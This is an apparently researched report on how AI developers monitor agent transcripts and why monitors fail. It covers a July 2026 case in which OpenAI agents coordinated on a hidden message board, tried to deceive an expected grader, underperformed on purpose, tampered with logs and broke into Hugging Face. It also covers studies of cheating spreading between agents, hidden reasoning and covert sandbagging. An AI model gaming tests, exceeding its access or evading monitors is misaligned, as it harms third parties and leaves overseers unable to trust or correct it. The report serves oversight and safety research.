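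Plans for more detection are going ahead while funding for pandemic response shrinks. *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal sequencing network. American states and localities have lost about $11.4 billion in pandemic response funding to cuts since the start of 2025, according to Abramsky's *Experts Sound the Alarm* (2026). That total covers much more than surveillance, so it doesn't show how much testing or reporting has stopped.

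Agencies also depend on records that other governments choose to share, and a government that reports an outbreak risks travel and trade restrictions. Four of the German team's 20 signals came from restricted official sources. On the day of screening, none of the four was in EIOS, even in the larger set of sources, though three appeared there later. The United States, whose withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, may now find such information harder to get, and AI can't find it in public news until someone publishes it.

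## How developers read their own agents' transcripts

Of the four kinds of record holder, AI developers that run their own agents should have the fewest gaps in their records. They can save everything the agents read, write and do, because all of it passes through computers they control. A health agency, by contrast, learns of an infection only if someone orders a test.

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were using AI to read many of their agents' transcripts. But in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems over several days, and the victim noticed before OpenAI did.

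### From transcript to response

In the sample transcript in the first table, an agent overwrites a test file at step 41 because the test still fails. Suppose it had been told to repair a program so that the program passes the test.

A monitoring system saves each agent's whole run. A cheap first check, such as a small model or a fixed rule, might flag every run that changes a test file. Programmers often have good reasons to change test files, so a stronger model reads the flagged runs in full and checks whether the instructions allowed the change. If they did not, the run goes to a person, who can restore the file, stop the agent or tell the team that trains the model.

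Offline monitoring reads only finished runs, so it can report that an agent overwrote a file but can't prevent it. To prevent the overwrite, a monitor has to judge the action before it takes effect, without seeing what the agent does next, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work.

OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents with its most powerful models instead of screening transcripts with a cheaper model first. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring there, wrote in *How we monitor internal coding agents* (March 2026) that this monitoring covered 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic. The main monitor at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. More severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

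The monitors caught agents encoding commands to get past monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. They had found no sabotage or scheming. A reader commented on the post that the system had flagged everything employees reported on their own, plus more, but called this a low bar because it doesn't show how the system would do against an agent trying to evade it. Williams replied that testing the monitors against such agents was a high priority.

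Another reader worried that a monitor might decline to report a copy of itself. OpenAI partly addresses this by having several monitors, including older models, read each run. The earlier example of a second reader raised the same problem of shared mistakes, but here a monitor might also miss something on purpose.

### What a bank can't do with a fraudster

A developer can rerun its agent from the same point and change one thing at a time. For example, if an agent changed a test file, the developer can rerun it with instructions that forbid changes to tests. If the agent then leaves the file alone, unclear instructions were probably part of the cause. Anthropic is using this method, along with others, to investigate incidents from the summer of 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

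A developer can also produce labeled misbehavior on purpose. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to a greater degree than before the training. Transcripts from such a model could help to test a monitor. But deliberately produced misbehavior may not resemble the kind that arises by accident, just as the artificial money launderers in the BIS project may not have behaved like real ones.

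Most importantly, the developer can change the agent. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, fixed the tasks that had caused the habit, and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

Training can also make agents harder to control. OpenAI describes one agent that had to recreate a hidden software library. The agent found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. The reward made similar behavior more likely. Google's improvements to its search engine made its flu estimates less accurate. In both cases, the company that held the records changed the behavior it was trying to track.

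### What the monitors covered

Both companies had concentrated on agents that write code for their staff. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, along with checks on proposed code changes and ordinary security monitoring. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on April 7 and corrected it three days later to make clear that it had tested only one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system, against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

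Developers monitored training runs and evaluations less closely. OpenAI says that its monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research, so the 99.9 percent figure did not cover the work in which the July break-in began. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterward. Limited monitoring is risky for evaluations of hacking ability, because developers run them with reduced safeguards and the tasks favor persistence in getting around obstacles.

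Both companies expanded their monitoring after the summer's incidents.

| Monitoring | What it covers | Speed and response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | A person reviews more severe cases within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Training and evaluation of its leading models, and internal coding; the goal is all work in which a model has tools | The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes; for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 |
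| Anthropic, evaluations before the summer | Some high-risk evaluations in real time, usually only a sample | Mostly automated review after the run |
| Anthropic, evaluations by late August 2026 | Attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and unexpected internet access | A classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Anthropic, other internal agents | Most forms of use | Offline monitoring |

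A sample can be enough when misbehavior is widespread. If 1,200 agents misbehave, a random 1 percent of transcripts will include about 12 of theirs. If only one agent does, the same sample has a 1 percent chance of including its transcript.

Some agents run without any monitoring. Less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic came from custom or local setups that its monitors could not reach. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Even a little unmonitored traffic can account for a large share of the risk if the people with unusual setups also have more access than most.

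A developer may also lack the records when somebody else runs its model. Between July 25 and 28, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access. In ten runs, the model acted against real targets. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August risk report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

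Even when a monitor correctly flags a problem, people may overrule it. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and a person had to decide on each task that the monitors flagged. During a month-long freeze beginning in April, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for problems such as opportunities to cheat. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer.

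### Searching the archive

A developer can still go back to transcripts it didn't read at the time. After OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found four evaluations in which a model had gained unauthorized access to the open internet. Because of a misconfiguration, the models were online even though Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access.

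One of the four incidents happened in January, but nobody discovered it until August. A company that deleted its records after 90 days, the standard retention period for network logs according to Mandiant, could not have found it this way.

Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 120 million, which is far rarer than the intrusions in Axelsson's example. If a first model wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless transcripts, it would raise about 4,800 false alarms, or 1,200 for each incident found. A stronger model could read 4,800 transcripts in full, so the search is feasible if the first model is cheap to run and doesn't miss the incidents. The true number of incidents may be higher than four, since Anthropic could have missed some.

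The archive is most useful if it contains the original text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous material in chats with contractors. The setting also stopped the system from recording which chats the filters had flagged, so reviewers had no list of suspicious ones. But Anthropic still had the transcripts, and it later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about 1 for every 110,000 chats. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them.

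Those were records of people using a model, but a developer can search agents' transcripts the same way. Researchers outside the large developers also have tools for searching transcripts in bulk, including Docent, from the research organization Transluce, and software from the UK AI Security Institute.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A developer can record some of what happens inside the model as well as the text it produces. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next words from them. A monitor that reads activations might detect something that never appears in the agent's text.

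Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants such monitors. As models improve, they can do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the agent at step 41 wrote only "updating the tests," a monitor reading the text would have less evidence of the agent's reasoning.

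*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model recognized that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

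The descriptions can still be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful or readable descriptions. The researchers did find that the descriptions became more informative during training. The method may also take a lot of compute to run on every step, because the translator starts out as a copy of the model it describes. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

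### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of reading transcripts after an incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the transcripts of agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

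The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, mostly without realizing that some tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

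OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal service. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there and that other agents could see the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

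Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings without solving the tasks. Submitting them would have earned full marks. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that cheated. They spent days trying to deceive this model, though OpenAI had set up no such check. Some deliberately ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the other agents.

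The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Most of the agents that joined were trying to learn how the scoring worked, and many were also looking for solutions. On July 10, one found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

### What OpenAI noticed at the time

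OpenAI's staff had several warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert when agents began scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and realized that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

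On July 4, the agents' activity overwhelmed the package service and shut it down. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaw the agents had used and restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7. Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, according to OpenAI, and agents created a new one the next day.

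OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it ended. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know whose agent it was, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an OpenAI security tool flagged agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

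Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The clearest failure to act followed the June 27 alert, two weeks before the break-in. The staff who investigated the alert correctly identified what the agents were doing. The fifth premise, that the holder is willing and able to act in time, failed here. Better reading might have shown how serious the activity was, but OpenAI already knew enough to stop the run.

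### What the transcripts showed afterward

Once investigators knew about the message board, they could easily find the relevant transcripts. OpenAI searched the transcripts for the board's address and found 1,196 agents that had used it. Adding these agents' transcripts to an earlier selection gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

The security tools had detected an attack on the network, and the transcripts also showed the reason for it. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another recognized the attack as malicious and refused to join. Such objections rarely stopped the other agents, but they would have helped a monitor because they made the misbehavior explicit.

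Agents had also tampered with some of the records. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while the system ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. OpenAI's report gives a different impression, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler tampering and found none, but could not rule it out.

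The records had other gaps. To check how complete they were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had transcripts for well over 95 percent of the relevant agents, but that these covered only a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity, because parts of many transcripts were missing. Some had lost material when the system reset an agent's environment. Agents had also exchanged files through outside services.

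Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, compared with 3 cents per note for the hospital search for bird flu exposure. At $300 each, reading Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would cost more than $140 billion, although most of them were probably much shorter.

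The AI readers also made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to accept an attacking agent's own view of events. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, but the reader's summary did not make the deception clear. About 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model as the readers. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the readers had lied to protect those agents, but doubted they would have noticed such lies.

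The investigators believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors but could not have finished in anything like six days. Accepting more errors for speed may make sense in an investigation, since people can check the most important findings, but they can't check every alert while agents are running.

### Could a monitor have stopped it?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how many agents took part and how openly they wrote about it. But OpenAI made the claim after improving its searches for this kind of behavior with hindsight. Verizon's investigators had the same problem when they judged what a victim could have found in its logs. A fair test would use incidents that the system's designers had not seen.

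The new rules for responding to alerts may matter more than the monitor. Under the June procedures, staff could let a run continue while they investigated an alert. OpenAI now expects them to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the monitor also notifies them within 30 minutes, as intended, the response takes about an hour. That would have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers. It would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which takes seconds. Anthropic's classifier can block such an action before it runs, if it correctly flags the action as dangerous.

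False alarms are more disruptive when the default is to pause. Suppose a developer monitors 10 million runs a day and the monitor wrongly raises its most severe alert on 1 in a million. Staff would have to deal with ten false emergencies a day, any of which might halt an expensive experiment. They would feel pressure to dismiss alerts quickly, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with flawed training tasks.

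Reading transcripts afterward can still prevent later harm. OpenAI reviewed millions of old runs and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during training and shared information through unauthorized channels. It can now fix the tasks that rewarded this behavior. It could also act on every copy of a model, whereas a bank that catches one fraudster can't control the others. By July 23, OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of the attack, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model. That kept the model from doing more damage, but Wijk and colleagues could not run it again to find out why it had behaved as it did.

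## When the agent being watched writes the record

In step 41 of the sample transcript, the developer's system recorded the agent's action, overwriting a test file, and the result. The agent itself wrote the reasoning, "the test still fails, so I will change the test." Bank and network logs contain almost no such reasoning. A fraudster chooses the amount and the store, and an intruder chooses file names, but neither has to write out a plan that the record holder will keep.

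An agent's written reasoning gives developers an advantage that no bank has, as long as they can trust that reasoning. But training shapes how an agent writes as well as what it does, so the reasoning can become less informative even if nobody tampers with a log. The record of actions is more reliable, although agents in the July 2026 incident falsified small parts of that too.

### Why agents write down their plans

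A language model produces text one short piece, or token, at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that a long enough series of steps that each depend on the one before has to pass through the written reasoning, or chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. People can usually understand this text because models learned to write from human language.

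The argument is strongest for misbehavior that takes planning, because a model may be unable to sabotage a large project without working out the steps in writing. Overwriting a test file takes little thought, so the agent at step 41 probably explained itself out of habit, and that habit could disappear. Even on a hard task, as Korbak and colleagues point out, a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning.

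Developers could lose this evidence in several ways. Heavier training on results alone might make a model's written reasoning drift away from readable English. Rewarding the reasoning for being short or inoffensive might remove information needed for monitoring. Training the final answers to look good could change the reasoning too, because the same model writes both. New designs might also let models think at length without words.

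### Measuring what a monitor can learn

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 tests of "monitorability," or how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behavior. In some tests, the researchers give the agent a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. Others use math problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the agent used. In the rest, the researchers can check independently whether the agent cheated, and the monitor must judge this from the transcript.

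In almost every test, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Agents that reasoned longer were easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned longer could roughly match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing. Asking an agent about its behavior afterward also helped, mainly because the agent wrote new reasoning before answering.

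OpenAI also looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program scores its attempts. Monitorability did not decline much over two of the company's largest such runs, though OpenAI warned that larger runs might give different results.

In its basic form, the score for these tests is

hit rate × (1 − false alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. But the score is a poor guide when misbehavior is rare. A monitor that catches 81 percent of misbehavior with no false alarms scores 0.81, and so does one that catches all of it but also flags 19 percent of harmless runs. If 1 run in 10,000 involves misbehavior, every alarm from the first monitor is correct, while the second raises about 1,900 false alarms for each true one.

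Rare misbehavior can also distort the monitorability score. In one test, models seemed to become harder to monitor late in training when they gave wrong answers on purpose. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this apparent decline in monitorability to chance. The model had almost stopped giving wrong answers deliberately, so the test mostly measured how well monitors could explain random errors. The researchers now use some samples to find problems where the effect is real and the rest to score the monitor.

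### A decline in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI judged that models' control over their own reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that point. Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had much more of this control than GPT-5.6 Sol and was substantially harder to monitor.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, OpenAI's test (reasoning of about 1,000 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
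| Same ability, UK AI Security Institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Math problems solved half the time without written reasoning, by difficulty in minutes | 3.6 | 30.9 |
| Severe flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The first two rows come from harmless instructions, such as writing only in lowercase letters. They matter because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to write misleading reasoning. The third row suggests that Astra can do much more without writing anything down, though the institute warns that the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

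Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained in a few tests. In one, on health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave other reasons for them.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But monitors that read everything, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally did worse on Astra. Sol was the monitor in these comparisons and may interpret its own writing more easily, which could explain some of the gap. It would not explain why Astra left some of its reasoning unwritten.

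OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct training pressure on the reasoning, and it doubts that a change in the model's design is responsible. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

The argument that hard tasks require written reasoning has held up better. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult math problems during a coding task, a monitor that read the whole transcript always detected this. The risk may therefore be limited mostly to misbehavior that Astra can manage without much written reasoning, but the range of misbehavior it can manage this way is growing.

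A less informative record also makes misbehavior harder to count. The last row of the table shows 53 percent fewer severe flags for Astra, but OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the reasoning, which had become less revealing. If false alarms are negligible, missed misbehavior could explain the whole drop only if the monitor's hit rate on Astra were less than half its hit rate on Sol. Astra probably behaved better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

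### Training that hides reasoning, and training that restores it

OpenAI researchers found in early 2025 that penalizing a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them and keep misbehaving, as Vaid (2026) recounts in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues later found that this can happen even when training penalizes only the model's actions, and that the concealment carries over to new tasks. Leaving the reasoning out of the grading therefore doesn't fully protect it.

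Training can also repair some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, have a model attempt the same task several times and reward reasoning that helps to predict what the model then did. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, the reward is

log [probability of the output after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that output after the reasoning from each attempt].

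Suppose a model makes four attempts and one of them cheats. If the cheating code has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.275 and the reward is about 1.07. If the reasoning is so vague that the code is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or evade a particular monitor. It also penalizes changes in what the model does after a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from inventing a private language.

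The researchers tried this on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. The monitor's hit rate rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, and its false alarm rate from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Rewarding only longer reasoning raised the hit rate to 3.9 percent. The monitor still misses more than 60 percent of the repaired model's cheating. If 1 run in 1,000 involved cheating, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct at these rates.

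### Agents that try to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to aim for the grader's approval instead of the result its developer wants. The two aims usually lead to the same behavior, so they are hard to tell apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated them by changing what models believed about the grader.

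Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader preferred one style of Python code and the company's leaders preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy adopted the grader's preferred style, the model was following the grader. The documents had to give the leaders a different preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone shared it.

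The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented EU law. The model's preferences among those three changed much less. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then decide whether to break the promise to finish its task.

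| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents said the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The model often, but not always, stated its choice in its written reasoning. In tests designed to bring out this behavior, two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but wrote about the grader in only 30 to 32 percent.

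Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader. An agent that seeks approval might therefore behave well where it expects a monitor to object and worse elsewhere, so the rate of misbehavior in monitored runs would be a poor guide to the rate in unmonitored ones. Suppose a developer monitors 99 percent of a million runs, and agents misbehave in 1 of every 10,000 runs they believe are monitored and in 1 of every 100 others. If they always guess correctly which runs are monitored, there are 99 cases in the monitored runs and 100 in the unmonitored ones, where the developer would have expected one based on the monitored rate.

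That is an extrapolation, because the researchers changed the o3 versions' beliefs about what the grader wanted, not about whether a monitor was present. Those versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

### Cheating that spreads

Base-rate calculations usually treat harmful events as independent, but agents that share their work can copy one another. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests and to report any task they could not complete.

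When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which the system labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Four percent cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent of those who saw an accepted cheat in it. Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

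Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents also started cheating when no cheat was planted. In one experiment, 33 percent of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. The likely cause was a sentence in their instructions explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

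In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. A single planted cheater was enough to start the spread, and the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12 percent. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. But in another experiment, where agents started a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record.

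A developer can use this clustering to find more cheating. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of the agents that cheat and 5 percent of those that don't. At the cheating rates in Vaid's networks, 27 percent of its alarms would be correct for agents without a cheating neighbor, and 93 percent for agents with one. So once the developer confirms one case of cheating, it should read the transcripts of every agent that could have seen that case.

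Clustering also makes a monitor's blind spots more harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheats would almost never miss 100 unrelated ones in a row, but if 100 agents copy the same cheat and the monitor doesn't recognize it, it may miss all 100.

### Monitors built from the same model

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent might share that agent's blind spots. In one of Vaid's experiments, the reviewer and the workers both ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, yet the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model can evidently recognize cheating that it would commit itself. But of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat, nearly always with the label "rejected," 59 cheated anyway. The review didn't stop the cheating from spreading because the rejected code stayed in the shared record. Vaid proposes testing whether removing it would help.

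This result is only modestly reassuring about same-model monitors, because the rule was explicit and the reviewer could find the violation in the submitted code. The figure also leaves out false alarms.

A monitor and the agent it watches seem more likely to make the same errors where the rules are vague. OpenAI found that Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary programming, while Sol more openly said it was getting around a restriction. A monitor with the same training as Astra might accept Astra's description.

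A same-model monitor may also have been trained to agree with human reviewers. If those reviewers wrongly dismissed some alarms, as Anthropic's did, the monitor could learn to stop raising such alarms. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues make this plausible but did not test monitors.

### Planting test cases

A developer can measure how much misbehavior a monitor misses by planting examples and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches all of 300 planted cases, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses less than about 1 percent of cases like those.

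In one set of tests, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a replica of the company's systems during an ordinary coding task, then removed that instruction from the transcript before a monitor read it. Monitors that saw only the reasoning missed many more cases with Astra than with Sol. A specialized monitor that read the whole transcript missed almost none. OpenAI's regular monitoring system did not always give these cases the top priority level, which alerts the security team immediately.

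In another test, Astra was told to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read everything caught every successful attack. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning also caught them all when Astra didn't know about the monitor, but caught substantially fewer when Astra knew. A record of actions can therefore make up for much of what the reasoning leaves out, at least when the harmful act is easy to spot.

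Monitoring actions helps much less when the misbehavior looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose on tests of dangerous knowledge, which developers use to decide what safeguards a model needs. When it also told them to avoid detection, a specialized monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors and less than 11 percent of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none from either model, although it had the whole transcript. Lohn's mathematical limit applies to the answers here, because a deliberate wrong answer can be identical to an accidental one. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

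Other kinds of evidence might help in such cases. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training runs, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

Planted tests cover only the misbehavior their designers thought of, and they don't show how often an agent would misbehave without instructions. An agent might also recognize a test and act differently. Apollo Research evaluated Astra before its release and found that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do.

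An agent that hid its misbehavior only outside tests could inflate a monitor's measured hit rate. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its cheating less visible in its reasoning, it did so to some extent, which suggests that a misaligned model could mislead its developer this way. Realistic tests reduce the danger, and OpenAI built its sabotage tests from employees' actual coding sessions.

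## Who else can see a developer's records

Most of what the public knows about misbehaving agents comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI chose which tests of Astra to publish, and Anthropic chose which transcripts to search for incidents. If cheap analysis favors whoever holds the transcripts, it favors the developer over regulators, customers and the public, as well as its agents. A regulator can buy the same AI models to analyze transcripts, but it has access to very few of them.

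Customers are somewhat better off, because a company that runs an agent on its own systems can log what the agent does there. But developers often give customers only a summary of the agent's written reasoning. The developer decides which records its customers can search, as the supplier did with the mailbox log in the Storm-0558 case.

### What METR concluded

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It let the evaluator METR read the internal version, which contains material missing from the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's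 safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. That error will matter more as models improve, because limited capabilities will no longer keep the risk low.

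Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but could not check it against the transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

METR had far more access for a second study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

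This time Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. This study had much better access than the review that drew on a single document, which was published uncut. The two covered different subjects, but an outsider who sees more confidential material will generally have more to leave out.

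The same study, Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. The public wording left out most of this doubt, though it was not false.

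That doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research greatly accelerated by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

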